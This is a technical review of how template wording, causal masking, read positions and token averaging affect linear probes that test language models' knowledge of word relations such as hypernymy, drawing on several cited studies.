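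Naming the relation in the template changes what a probing experiment tests. "A dog is a kind of animal" is true and "A dog is a kind of table" is false, so a probe can succeed by detecting whether the sentence is plausible. That result may be worth knowing, but it shows whether the model recognises hypernymy when a sentence asserts it. The template also doesn't separate all the labels equally well. Hypernym pairs make true sentences, while antonym pairs and random pairs both make false ones, and the wording doesn't help to tell those two apart.

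The phrase may also express more than one relation. Proietti and Lenci point out that "The dog is part of the mammals" and "Mary has a son" use the standard wordings for parts and wholes, although neither sentence describes a part of anything.

*Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs* (2026) raises a different objection to prompts such as "a robin is a type of", which the model has to complete with "bird" or "animal". Whether and how two words are related affects how often they occur in the same sentence, and in which order. A model might therefore get the right answer from these patterns alone, and it is hard to tell how much it relied on them.

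The objection concerns predicted words, but it also applies to any template that puts both words into one sentence. No infix is completely neutral between word pairs, not even "and", since people write "cats and dogs" far more often than "dogs and animals".

"Relates to" does not favour synonyms over antonyms or hypernyms, so it is a reasonable choice for telling relations apart. But it presupposes some relation, which makes it odd with unrelated words such as dog and table. "She wrote the words A and B" is safer for telling related pairs from random ones.

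### The spelling study as a model of design

Nielsen and colleagues' study of British and American spelling is from 2023 and its models are old, but the design is still worth copying. They started from 1,706 words with two spellings, kept the 1,266 whose differences follow a few rules (such as -our and -or), and drew 16,028 pairs. One of their templates was "My preferred words are ..., ..., and tree." Each pair went into it in four combinations:

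| First word | Second word | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| American | American | My preferred words are realize, center, and tree. |
| American | British | My preferred words are realize, centre, and tree. |
| British | American | My preferred words are realise, center, and tree. |
| British | British | My preferred words are realise, centre, and tree. |

The sentence only lists words, so a verb can stand next to a noun. "Preferred" is spelled the same in both varieties, whereas "favourite" would have marked the sentence as belonging to one of them. Nielsen and colleagues did not expect any single sentence to be perfectly neutral, so they wrote 29 and averaged the results. The set also includes "Please spell ... and ... correctly" and "Say ... and ... again". They also made a version of each template with ten neutral words between the slots, starting with "flower" and "interesting".

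They measured the probabilities of words, not hidden states. The main model was T5, which has both an encoder and a decoder and learned by filling gaps in text. It received the first word and a gap in place of the second. Nielsen and colleagues then took the probabilities of the two possible spellings and rescaled them to add up to 1:

| First word | Distance to the second word | American second word | British second word |
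|---|---|---|---|
| American | adjacent | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| British | adjacent | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| American | separated | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| British | separated | 0.48 | 0.52 |

T5's spelling of the second word depends on the spelling of the first. Changing the first word from British to American raises the probability of an American second word by 0.47 when the words are adjacent (0.86 − 0.39) and by 0.35 when they are separated. Showing this requires the rows with a British first word, because American spellings dominate T5's training text and the 0.86 in the first row could alone mean that T5 nearly always chooses them. In the training text, the same differences are 0.53 and 0.66, so T5 comes close to the text when the words are adjacent but falls well short when they are separated.

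The results also varied across the 29 templates, with a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.02 after an American first word and 0.05 to 0.06 after a British one. For separated words, the British average of 0.52 is well within one standard deviation of 0.5, so a researcher with just one template could easily have found a slight preference in either direction.

Many of the 29 templates are also alike. Fifteen are versions of "She wrote the words ... and ...", with "she", "I", "he", "we" or "Mary" as the subject and one of three endings. Unrelated sentences would probably have differed more.

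Fixed text after the second word can change the measured effect, even when that text is the same for both spellings. GPT-2 predicts only from left to right, so Nielsen and colleagues scored it in two ways. They used either the probability of the second word alone, such as "harbour", or the probability of that word together with the rest of the sentence, "harbour, and tree". For adjacent pairs, including the rest of the sentence cut the effect of the first word from 0.51 to 0.18. After a British first word, the share of British second words fell from 0.64 to 0.49. Although the ending has nothing to do with spelling, its probability depended on how the word before it was spelled.

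A list of mentions also works with made-up words. Nielsen and colleagues invented ten, such as glavour/glavor and mentre/menter, and put them in the second slot. With these, a real first word shifted T5's choice by only 0.12, down from 0.47. T5 had apparently learned which spellings of particular words go together, but much less about endings such as -our in general.

### Whether the pair needs a sentence

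Leaving out the sentence altogether avoids every problem of grammar and wording. Pitarch and colleagues tested this by comparing seven input formats, some with a full sentence and some with little more than the two words. In three of them the model fills a gap with a word that stands for the relation, such as "contrary" for antonyms. In the other four, a classifier reads the relation from a special token at the start of the input. These are the results for the large version of RoBERTa, an encoder model similar to BERT, averaged over five training runs:

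| Input | CogALexV | HyperLex, random split | HyperLex, split by words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 'A' separator 'B' | 0.743 | 0.741 | 0.755 |
| A separator B | 0.728 | 0.152 | 0.287 |
| Today, I finally discovered the relation between A and B. | 0.762 | 0.774 | 0.669 |
| The same sentence, with the answer added during training | 0.119 | – | – |
| 'A' gap 'B' | 0.750 | 0.828 | 0.789 |
| A gap B | 0.758 | 0.749 | 0.654 |
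| Today, I finally discovered the relation between A and B: A is the gap of B. | 0.756 | 0.814 | 0.794 |

CogALexV is a deliberately difficult set of word pairs with four relations and a random class. Its score is F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the four relations. The HyperLex score is the rank correlation with human ratings.

On CogALexV, the long sentence beat the quoted pair by 0.019 and the unquoted pair by 0.034. On four other collections, the three formats scored within 0.014 of one another. Pitarch and colleagues conclude that minimal inputs work about as well as elaborate ones. They suggest that a made-up context may even hurt performance, because without one the model can settle on the sense of each word that suits the pair. The smaller version of BERT benefited more from the sentence, scoring 0.562 with it and 0.499 with the unquoted pair.

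The results on HyperLex's random split look stranger, because the same template scored 0.741 with quotation marks and 0.152 without them. Quotation marks can hardly contain that much information about hypernymy, and the gap was far smaller in the smaller version of RoBERTa (0.737 with them and 0.652 without).

Unstable training is a more likely cause. Pitarch and colleagues report that some runs with the two shortest classification formats failed to converge, meaning that training got stuck at a poor solution, and they had to restart those runs. They describe this for small models and small datasets and do not connect it to the 0.152. But one good run at about 0.75 and four runs near zero would average 0.15. If that is what happened, the score reflects how often training failed rather than how well the model can classify a bare pair.

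The overall scores also don't show the difference between nouns and verbs. HyperLex has 2,163 noun pairs and only 453 verb pairs. With the long sentence, the correlation on the random split was 0.790 for nouns and 0.631 for verbs. Verbs did worse in every format, so the wording of the sentence was not the only reason for the gap.

All of these scores come from fine-tuned models, in which training changed the model's weights along with the classifier's. Over ten passes through thousands of examples, such a model can learn how to process two words and a separator, and to collect information about their relation at the token the classifier reads. A frozen model can't adapt like this. It processes "dog animal" like any other fragment of text, and the probe can use only the information that reaches the token it reads. The small advantage of sentences under fine-tuning therefore doesn't show whether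 a word pair needs a sentence when the model is frozen.

The format that scored 0.119 cannot isolate the effect of new wording, because the test changed the template and removed the answer at the same time. During training, the sentence continued with the answer, in the form "A is the [label] of B". At test time it stopped after "the relation between A and B". Pitarch and colleagues attribute the low score to this difference between the training and test texts. But a model that sees the answer in its input can get every training example right without learning anything about the two words, which leaves it no basis for a prediction once the answer is gone. The format also scored 0.934 on one of the other collections, ROOT9, almost the same as the 0.937 for the sentence without the answer. Pitarch and colleagues do not explain this exception.

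Recent work on frozen models doesn't settle whether a template helps. Diera and Scherp's probes on Llama 3.1 lost 17 points of mean accuracy when given bare pairs instead of sentences, but they had been trained only on sentences. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) embedded each word on its own and tested the vectors on analogies between word pairs. Two commercial models did best, while two older sentence encoders often ranked above all the open-source language models. The study didn't compare input formats, so it can't show whether a template would have helped.

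Cao and colleagues probed six relations without a shared template and measured how much the words and their contexts each contributed. In the causal model, which is a decoder, the words tended to matter more. The context mattered more in the masked models, which are encoders like BERT, and in diffusion models, which generate text by gradually refining it. A decoder might therefore lose less than an encoder when the sentence is removed, although the contexts in this study were not templates.

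Settling the question for a particular frozen model would require training and testing one probe on bare pairs and another on sentences, with the same words, layers and read position for both. This adds little work to an experiment that already has a template, since the bare pair is only one more input format.

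## Text before and between the words

A template's fixed text can change the hidden states of the two words. In a decoder model, text can affect only what comes after it, so the prefix can affect both words, the infix only the second, and the suffix neither. In an encoder, all three can affect both words.

### What each token can use

In each attention layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value for every token. How well one token's query matches another token's key determines how much of the other token's value goes into the first token's new vector. Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling*, write this step for a decoder as

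$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top} + M}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the tokens' queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the length of a query. $M$ is the causal mask, a square matrix with zeros on and below its diagonal and $-\infty$ above it. The softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and rescales the results to add up to 1. Since the exponential of $-\infty$ is zero, each token gives zero weight to every token after it.

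For the running example, this leaves each token with the following text:

| Position | Token | Text its hidden state can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | The |
| 2 | word | The word |
| 3 | dog | The word dog |
| 4 | relates | The word dog relates |
| 5 | to | The word dog relates to |
| 6 | animal | The word dog relates to animal |
| 7 | . | The word dog relates to animal. |

The limit holds however many layers the model has. Before the first layer, each vector depends only on its own token and position. Suppose that at some layer the vectors at positions 1 to 3 depend only on "The word dog". The next layer's attention gives position 3 a mixture of only those three vectors, and the feed-forward network processes each position separately. The new vector at "dog" therefore depends on the same three words, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer.

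This is why "dog" has the same hidden state whether the sentence ends in "animal" or "table". *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) also notes that when sentences share an opening, their vectors for that opening are "identical by construction".

The argument assumes standard attention, in which a token's key stays fixed once the model has computed it. *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys* (2025) proposes a variant that updates the keys of earlier tokens as later ones arrive. In such a model, the key stored for "dog" could contain information about "animal", so a researcher would have to check which vector the software records.

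An encoder has no causal mask, so the two words can draw on each other.

### The first word as a null control

In a decoder, the vector at the first word is the same for every second word $b$. The second-word term $\beta_b$ and the joint term $\delta_{a,b}$ of the word-pair part are therefore zero there, leaving only the first-word term $\alpha_a$. No probe can find the relation between the words at that position, however large the model or the training set, so the first word is a useful null control. If a probe does better than chance at "dog", its score measures how well the first word alone predicts the label.

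That can be a lot. The best possible accuracy for a probe that has only the first word is

$$\sum_a P(a)\,\max_r P(r \mid a)$$

where $P(a)$ is the share of pairs that begin with word $a$, and $P(r \mid a)$ is the share of those pairs that have relation $r$. Suppose "dog" begins four pairs, one each for hypernym, hyponym, synonym and random. A probe can get only one of the four right. "Beagle" also begins four pairs, but three of them are hypernym pairs (with "dog", "mammal" and "animal") and one is random. Guessing "hypernym" every time gets three right. Over the eight pairs, the first word alone allows an accuracy of 50%, although there are four labels.

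Keeping the test words out of the training set lowers this figure but may not bring it down to chance. A probe can still learn from other words that hypernym pairs tend to begin with a specific word and hyponym pairs with a general one.

The control also catches programming mistakes. The vectors for "dog" should agree across all pairs that begin with "dog", apart from rounding error, and should differ from the vectors for "cat". If they don't, the code is probably reading the wrong token. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake of this kind. Software that processes several texts at once pads the shorter ones with empty tokens. The paper's code was written for padding at the end, but the Gemma-2 models had it at the beginning. As a result, Gemma-2-9B seemed to name a word's first letter correctly only 9.8% of the time, although it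 was right every time when it generated text freely.

A probe at the second word can beat the first-word control even if the model doesn't combine the two words, because the second word alone also helps predict the label. A stricter baseline runs each word through the model separately, concatenates the two vectors, and trains the same linear probe on the result. Each of its scores is a sum, $s(a,b) = f(a) + g(b)$.

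Such a probe can do more than one might expect. It can tell hypernym pairs from hyponym pairs by comparing how general the two words are. But it can't reliably recognise which words belong together, because for any additive score

$$s(\text{dog, animal}) + s(\text{car, vehicle}) = s(\text{dog, vehicle}) + s(\text{car, animal})$$

If both pairs on the left score above some threshold, the two on the right cannot both score below it. A linear probe that separates many such sets of four must be using the joint term.

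None of this works for the first word of the pair in an encoder, because the vector for "dog" already depends on "animal". To get a control, the researcher has to remove the second word from the sentence, for example by replacing it with the model's mask token.

### Swapping the words

In a decoder, only the hidden state at the second word can encode the relation, because the state at the first word is computed without the second. Swapping the words therefore changes which one can encode it. In "The word animal relates to dog.", the hidden state at "animal" depends only on "The word animal", so the joint term can appear at "dog" but not at "animal".

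| | "The word dog relates to animal." | "The word animal relates to dog." |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" in a decoder | depends on "dog" only | depends on both words |
| "animal" in a decoder | depends on both words | depends on "animal" only |
| Either word in an encoder | depends on both words | depends on both words |

Swapping the two words also changes the correct label from hypernym to hyponym, while synonym and antonym pairs keep their labels. A researcher who reads the model at "dog" in both orders therefore changes both the label and the text available at that word. Reading the second slot in both orders, whichever word is in it, gives a cleaner comparison. In an encoder, the swap leaves the available words the same but still changes their positions and the sentence's meaning.

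Repeating the text can give the first word access to the second without altering the model. Springer and colleagues enter the whole text twice, with an instruction such as "Rewrite the sentence", and use only the vectors from the second copy. In "The word dog relates to animal. The word dog relates to animal.", the second "dog" comes after the first "animal", so its vector can carry information from "animal".

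They tested whether repeating a sentence gives its early tokens information about later words. Using Mistral-7B, they compared a query with two sentences that shared its first half. One continued with a paraphrase of the query's second half and the other with something different in meaning. When each sentence appeared once, the vectors for the first half were the same in all three. When each sentence was repeated, the vectors for the first half of the query's second copy were typically closer to those of the paraphrase than to those of the other sentence, so the early tokens had picked up information about the words after them.

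The alternative is to remove the causal mask, but the model was never trained to work without it. Kukić and colleagues compared repetition with mask removal on tasks that require a label for every token, such as finding names in a text. After fine-tuning, repetition had the higher average score in all seven decoders they tested. Its margin over removing the mask from every layer ranged from less than half a point in Mistral-7B (83.8 against 83.3) to more than four points in the smallest Qwen3 model (79.7 against 75.4).

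Neither study tested relations between words. Repetition at least leaves a frozen model unchanged, but it removes the null control, because the text before the second "dog" now changes with the pair.

### How far a prefix moves a word

In a decoder, the prefix is the only part of the template that can affect the model's representation of the first word. Acharya and colleagues measured the effect of a prefix on single words in a study of what language models represent about spelling. They probed 16 open-weight models from seven families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, for properties such as a word's last letter.

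The baseline was the neutral sentence *The word "cat" appears in this sentence.* In a decoder, the tokens of "cat" can draw only on *The word* and the opening quotation mark before them, so a probe there measures what the model represents about the word when no question comes before it. The probe was a logistic regression, trained separately at each of 12 layers and tested only on words outside its training set.

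The baseline for the probe is a word-only floor rather than chance, because simple facts about a word can predict its spelling. The floor comes from classifiers that don't use the language model and get only facts such as the word's length and the set of letters in it. For the last letter, the best of these classifiers was right 54.7% of the time. The probe on the word's last token beat the floor in all 16 models, by an average of 31 percentage points. About 70% of this advantage was already there before the first layer, in the vectors that the model looks up for each token.

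Some of that may come from recognising tokens instead of letters. The training and test sets shared no whole words, but they could share word pieces, so a test word could end in a piece that also appeared in training.

A probe can also miss a property at the word but detect it later in the sentence. For word length, a probe at the word scored only 0.003 above its floor, but after a question about length, a probe on the prompt's final token scored 0.193 above the floor. Asking about the last letter raised the final token's advantage for that property from 0.115 to 0.356. The gain from asking was larger in larger models.

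The most important result for templates comes from putting a question before the word. With the prompt *The last letter of the word "cat" is*, the probe at "cat" did better than in the neutral sentence in all 16 models, by 0.062 on average. Because the question comes before the word, the causal mask allows it to affect the result at "cat". The improvement alone does not show that the model prepares the spelling of "cat" because it has been asked for it.

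But the two prompts also differ in the text right before the word. Acharya and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up, with criteria they had written down in advance, and added a third prompt: *In the word "cat", the last letter is*. Here the question comes after the word and can't affect it. If the question was responsible for the gain, "In the word" should have scored about the same as "The word", with an average difference of less than 0.02. The table gives the differences in the probe's accuracy at the word's last token:

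| Property | Question first, minus "In the word" | Models in which this was positive | "In the word", minus "The word" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last letter | +0.021 | 11 of 16 | +0.041 |
| Most frequent letter | +0.019 | 15 of 16 | +0.020 |
| First letter | +0.007 | 11 of 16 | −0.014 |
| Word length | +0.089 | 16 of 16 | +0.063 |

For the last letter, changing "The word" to "In the word" accounts for 0.041 of the 0.062, about two thirds. The remaining 0.021 is not statistically significant. The most frequent letter passed the test for an effect of the question but failed the control, because changing the prefix had an effect of the same size. Averaging over all of a word's tokens instead of reading only the last one gives similar results, with prefix effects of 0.051 for the last letter and 0.015 for the most frequent letter.

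Acharya and colleagues conclude that a question before the word adds nothing measurable beyond the effect of an arbitrary change of prefix. For word length, however, the question added 0.089 on top of the prefix effect, in all 16 models. Perhaps a model that has to compute a property, because it isn't stored with the word, can start at the word if the question comes first.

"In the word" may also suggest a question about spelling, because text that begins this way often goes on to discuss letters. A prefix such as "Yesterday the word" would have been a cleaner control.

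The prefix must have changed some words' vectors differently from others. Each prompt had its own linear probe, which would have absorbed any constant that the template added to every word, so a template offset can't explain the effect. Subtracting the template's mean would not have removed this interaction between prefix and word.

In this experiment, a harmless change of prefix typically moved the score by 0.02 to 0.05, which sets a lower limit on the differences between templates that are worth interpreting. A difference of 0.03 between a template that mentions a relation and one that doesn't would therefore mean little if their prefixes also differ. Finding the same difference in every model would show that the effect is real, but the prefix could still be its cause.

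The figure of 0.05 comes from spelling probes and may not hold for word relations. A researcher can find the equivalent figure for word relations by testing the same words with several prefixes that should make no difference, such as "The word", "In the word" and "Yesterday the word". Score differences smaller than the largest gap between these prefixes are not worth interpreting. Results for a single model need even more caution, because the choice of words also adds noise. When Acharya and colleagues repeated some measurements with three different samples of examples, the standard deviation was as high as 0.042.

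### Letting an algorithm write the template

Instead of choosing a neutral prefix and infix, one can search for the text that works best. Ushio, Camacho-Collados and Schockaert (2021), in *Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, did this in the first version of RelBERT. They describe a template by the lengths of its three parts:

$$T = (z_1, \dots, z_{\pi},\ a,\ z_{\pi+1}, \dots, z_{\pi+\tau},\ b,\ z_{\pi+\tau+1}, \dots, z_{\pi+\tau+\gamma})$$

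Here $\pi$, $\tau$ and $\gamma$ are the numbers of tokens in the prefix, infix and suffix, and each $z$ is a token of fixed text. The sentence "The word dog relates to animal." has $\pi = 2$, $\tau = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$. Ushio and colleagues report searching prefix lengths of 8 and 9, and lengths of 1 and 2 for the infix and suffix. Their best settings also include infixes and suffixes of length 3, so they must have searched that length too.

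The template positions were filled using two existing methods, AutoPrompt and P-tuning. AutoPrompt starts with a gap token in every position. It then picks a position at random and uses the gradient of the training loss to shortlist 50 tokens from the vocabulary. It tries each one and keeps the best if it lowers the loss. The resulting template consists of real tokens but need not be a sentence. P-tuning adds new tokens to the vocabulary and trains their input vectors directly, so the template may not correspond to any words at all.

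The loss in both cases rewarded templates that gave pairs with the same relation similar vectors. For pairs $a$ and $p$ with the same relation, and a pair $n$ with a different one, it is

$$\max\big(0,\ \lVert x_a - x_p \rVert - \lVert x_a - x_n \rVert + \varepsilon\big)$$

where $x$ is the average of the model's output vectors over the sentence. The loss reaches zero once the pair with the different relation is further away than the other by at least the margin $\varepsilon$.

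For comparison, they wrote five templates by hand, from two openings and three endings:

| Opening | Endings |
|---|---|
| Today, I finally discovered the relation between A and B: | "A is the gap of B", "B is A's gap", or only the gap |
| I wasn't aware of this relationship, but I just read in the encyclopedia that | "A is the gap of B" or "B is A's gap" |

After choosing a template, they fine-tuned the encoder RoBERTa with it. They tested the resulting vectors on multiple-choice analogy questions, in which the model has to find the pair whose relation is most like that of a given pair. These are the percentages of correct answers on five sets of questions:

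| Template | SAT | U2 | U4 | Google | BATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 69.5 | 66.2 | 65.3 | 92.4 | 78.8 |
| AutoPrompt | 61.0 | 61.4 | 63.0 | 88.2 | 74.6 |
| P-tuning | 54.0 | 58.3 | 55.8 | 83.4 | 72.1 |

The handwritten templates did better every time, which surprised Ushio and colleagues. With ALBERT, a smaller encoder, AutoPrompt's template scored 25.0% on the Google questions, the same as guessing, while a handwritten one scored 78.0%. When the task was instead to classify relations, the differences were smaller, and AutoPrompt did better on three of five collections. The training set had only about 20 word pairs for each of its 79 relations, so the learned templates may have overfitted.

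A later analysis by Ushio and colleagues suggests that the wording matters less than these results imply. They report that their attempt to extend the comparison of handwritten and learned templates was inconclusive. They also varied the first handwritten template and fine-tuned a smaller RoBERTa with each version. When they replaced "the relation" with phrases such as "the spaceship" or "pizza", the average over nine sets of analogy questions fell from 59.0 to between 56.2 and 58.0. Two more runs of the original template with different random seeds averaged 53.8 and 53.6, so chance in training had a larger effect than the change in wording.

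Removing "I discovered:" from "I discovered: A is the gap of B" had a larger effect, lowering the average from 61.7 to 51.7. The phrase carries no information about relations, but it keeps A from being the first word of the text, where RoBERTa's tokenizer can give it different tokens because no space comes before it. This may explain part of the drop, though each version had only one run.

These scores, like those of Pitarch and colleagues, come from fine-tuned models, so they don't show how much the wording matters for a probe on a frozen model.

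A template optimised for a task can no longer serve as a neutral control, because the search used the relation labels and the template now contains information about them. In effect, the template has become a powerful part of the probe, since it changes the input that the whole network processes. The best P-tuning template for RoBERTa had 14 trained tokens of 1,024 numbers each, which adds 14,336 trained values to those in the probe itself. To measure selectivity, the researcher would have to repeat the template search with arbitrary labels as well as retrain the probe. Choosing the best of five handwritten templates by their validation loss, as Ushio and colleagues did, is a much milder form of the same problem.

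### With and without the other noun

In a decoder, the infix affects how the model can use the first word when it processes the second, and it also puts distance between them. In Nielsen and colleagues' study of British and American spelling, adding ten words between the slots weakened the first word's effect on T5's spelling of the second but did not remove it. Compound nouns such as "mountain stream" have no infix. Kendrick, Ormerod and colleagues (2025) used them in *Investigating noun-noun compound relation representations in autoregressive large language models* to measure what a model gains from processing two nouns in one sentence.

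In the "together" condition, the compound appeared in a template such as "It is a mountain stream and". In the "separate" condition, each noun had its own sentence, "It is a mountain and" and "It is a stream and", and the two resulting vectors were averaged. Each vector was the hidden state at the last word, averaged over three versions of the template that ended in "and", "but" or "that". The decoders were GPT-2, Phi-1, Llama 3.2 3B and a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

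One experiment used 300 compounds in groups of five. In the group for "gas lamp", "battery lamp" and "cabin lamp" share its second noun, but only "battery lamp" shares its relation (the lamp uses the gas or the battery). "Gas car" and "gas hose" share its first noun, but only "gas car" shares its relation. Kendrick and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between compounds and correlated it with whether the compounds shared a relation. The correlation was consistently higher when the nouns were together. The difference was significant at nearly every layer in Llama, in the middle layers of GPT-2 and DeepSeek, and towards the later layers in Phi-1.

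The other experiment used 60 compounds for which 34 people had judged how well each of 18 relations fitted. A linear regression learned to predict these 18 numbers from the hidden states of 58 compounds and was then tested on the remaining two. It passed if its predictions $\hat y_i$ and $\hat y_j$ were closer to the right compounds than to each other's:

$$d(\hat y_i, y_i) + d(\hat y_j, y_j) < d(\hat y_i, y_j) + d(\hat y_j, y_i)$$

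A random guess passes the test half the time. Across all 1,770 ways of choosing the two test compounds, GPT-2 and DeepSeek did clearly better with the nouns together than with them separate. Phi-1 and Llama showed little difference. Kendrick and colleagues infer that these two models had learned during training which relations particular nouns tend to have, and could predict the relation from the separate words.

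The two experiments seem to disagree about Llama, but they differ in how well a single noun predicts the relation. In the groups of five, each repeated noun occurs with more than one relation. The 60 compounds are not grouped this way, so a regression can do well by learning, for example, that a stove usually uses something. The regression on separate nouns is also additive, like the side-by-side baseline above, so its success shows that much of the task needs no joint term.

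The separate condition is also at a disadvantage because averaging the two nouns' vectors discards their order. "Mountain stream" and "stream mountain" would get the same vector. Some of the together condition's advantage may therefore come from information about noun order. Placing the two vectors side by side would have kept that information.

Kendrick and colleagues also compared positions within the compound, where the first noun acts as a null control. "Gas" has the same hidden state in "gas lamp", "gas car" and "gas hose", so that state can't show which of them share a relation. The first noun's hidden states still correlated slightly with the relations, at most 0.09. This correlation can come from compounds that share their second noun, since "gas" is presumably closer in meaning to "battery" than to "cabin". Kendrick and colleagues suggest that the model has learned which relations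 a first noun usually enters into.

At the second noun, where the model can use both words, the correlation reached 0.17. It was highest at the word after the compound, with peaks between 0.16 and 0.21 across the four decoders.

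## Text after the words and the position that is read

Kendrick and colleagues found the relation easiest to detect at the word after the compound, which was the template's suffix. A suffix gives a decoder more tokens at which to combine the two words, but it cannot change the words' own hidden states. The suffix therefore matters only if the researcher reads its tokens or an average that includes them.

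### What a suffix can change

In a decoder, the hidden state at "animal" is the same in "The word dog relates to animal" and "The word dog relates to animal in some way", so a probe at that position must give both sentences the same score. If the scores differ, either the code has a mistake or the suffix has changed the word's own tokens, as a plural "s" would.

When a probe reads a decoder's activations at the second word, templates that differ only in their suffix are therefore equivalent. Agreement between them is not evidence of robustness, and the researcher can leave the suffix out.

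The vectors at the suffix tokens can depend on both words. They also have an advantage over the vector at the second word, because the suffix tokens are the same for every pair. The vector at "animal" starts out as the model's stored vector for "animal", and a probe may succeed by detecting that stored vector. The vector at a full stop starts out the same for every pair, so apart from small effects of position, any difference between pairs there must have come from the words through attention. That difference can still reflect one word alone, so the researcher needs the same baselines as before.

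In an encoder, a suffix can change every hidden state, so even a full stop has to be present for all the pairs or for none.

### Five places to read

| Read position | What it can contain | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of a word | In a decoder, the text up to and including that word; in an encoder, the whole sentence | For a single word, or for a relation if the word is the second of the pair |
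| Mean of a word's tokens | The same text, but in a decoder the earlier pieces depend on only part of the word | For split words in an encoder |
| Final token of the sentence | Both words and the whole template | When the token read should be the same for every pair |
| Mask token (encoders such as BERT) | The whole sentence, in a form suited to predicting a missing word | When the template has a natural gap for the relation |
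| Mean of the whole sentence | A mixture of words and template | When all sentences have the same number of tokens, or after the corrections described below |

Li and Subramani read the last piece of a split word because earlier studies had located word-level meaning there. Another reason applies in a decoder, where the causal mask prevents each piece's vector from depending on later pieces. Llama 3.1, for example, splits "corkscrew" into three pieces, the first of which is "c". The vector at "c" is the same for every word that starts with this token in the same template, yet it makes up a third of the average of the word's vectors. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026), a study of models that choose between given options, makes the same point about averaging any stretch of text in a causal model.

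Models that turn texts into vectors handle this in different ways. According to *Small Heads, Strong Decisions*, SGPT gives later tokens more weight in the average, LLM2Vec lets tokens attend in both directions so that a plain average works, and Qwen3 Embedding keeps causal attention and uses the last token. Developers trained each model further for its chosen method, so the models' success doesn't show which read position is best in a frozen model.

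Agarwal (2026), in *PoolBench*, compared 19 ways of reading three frozen decoders. The probes had to detect 17 properties of a passage, such as an academic tone or toxicity. The scores below are the probability that the probe ranks a passage with the property above one without it, so 0.5 is chance:

| Read position | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 0.767 | 0.775 | 0.768 | 0.770 |
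| Last token | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.751 | 0.764 |
| Mean of the last four tokens | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.742 | 0.760 |
| First token | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.507 | 0.502 |

The first token is at chance because of the causal mask. The last token does better than the mean in Llama but not in the other two models, and the average difference is only 0.006. Changing how the direction for a property is calculated makes a much larger difference, up to 0.147.

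Several properties in these averages, such as hedging and causation, have scores of about 0.4, which is below chance. Agarwal concludes that the models barely represent these properties at the layer tested. But the passages for these properties came in pairs, an original and a rewrite with the opposite label. If one was in the training data and the other in the test data, the probe would tend to give the test passage the other's label, which is always wrong. That could also explain the low scores.

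Two other studies also found no read position that was best overall. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), the mean contained useful context in earlier layers, while the last token generally did better in deeper ones, which is a reason to compare read positions over several layers. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the mean scored 0.006 to 0.015 higher than the last token at detecting sentiment in three models, but none of the differences were significant.

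All three studies probed properties of whole texts, and most of Agarwal's passages had 300 to 500 tokens. In a six-token template, each token affects the average far more.

### What goes into a sentence average

Take "The word dog relates to animal" without the full stop, and assume one token per word. The sentence average is

$$m = \frac{1}{6}\left(h_{\text{The}} + h_{\text{word}} + h_{\text{dog}} + h_{\text{relates}} + h_{\text{to}} + h_{\text{animal}}\right)$$

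Four of the six vectors belong to the template. In a decoder, they don't all behave alike:

| Vectors | What they depend on | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| The, word | the template only | 2/6 |
| dog, relates, to | the template and the first word | 3/6 |
| animal | the template and both words | 1/6 |

Only the vector at "animal" can contain the joint term that a relation probe needs to detect. Averaging can obscure this term by adding three vectors that vary with the first word alone. The factor of 1/6 is harmless by itself, because a linear probe can use larger weights. A suffix raises the share of vectors that can depend on both words. In "dog and animal are connected", three of the five vectors can, and in an encoder all five can.

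In a decoder, the vectors at "The" and "word" are the same for every pair. If every sentence has six tokens, they add the same constant to every average, and the probe can absorb it.

Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025), in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, tested a constant of this kind. They computed one vector for a comment and another for an instruction, such as "Check for toxicity", and averaged the two. Changing the instruction barely affected a toxicity probe, whose scores varied by at most 0.03 points for a given layer of BERT. The instruction always had half the weight, so it shifted every comment's vector by the same amount.

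In a sentence average, by contrast, the weight of the constant depends on the number of tokens. If the first word splits into two tokens, the sentence has seven, and the average divides everything by 7 instead of 6. Writing $c$ for the sum of the vectors at "The" and "word", the constant's contribution changes by

$$\frac{c}{6} - \frac{c}{7} = \frac{c}{42}$$

This difference has nothing to do with the word's meaning. Suppose that in one dimension $c$ is 84, while every other token has a value between −1 and 1:

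| Tokens in the two words | Tokens in the sentence | Contribution of the constant | Possible range of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 14 | 13.33 to 14.67 |
| 3 | 7 | 12 | 11.29 to 12.71 |
| 4 | 8 | 10.5 | 9.75 to 11.25 |

The ranges don't overlap, so a probe can read the token count from this one dimension without error. The total count can't distinguish "beagle, dog" from "dog, beagle", because it is the same in both orders. But if antonyms tend to be short, common words, the count could help separate them from random pairs.

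Centring does not solve this, because it subtracts the same mean from every average, and sentences of six and seven tokens still differ by 2 in the example. Standardising each dimension only rescales the difference. The problem also applies to Diera and Scherp, who averaged over all the tokens of each sentence.

### Why the first token matters most

A constant as large as 84 is plausible because the first token of a decoder often has an unusually large hidden state. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces this to one layer, after which the first token's vector is much longer and points in almost the same direction for every input. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) shows that values at the first position in GPT-2 are far outside the range of those at all other positions.

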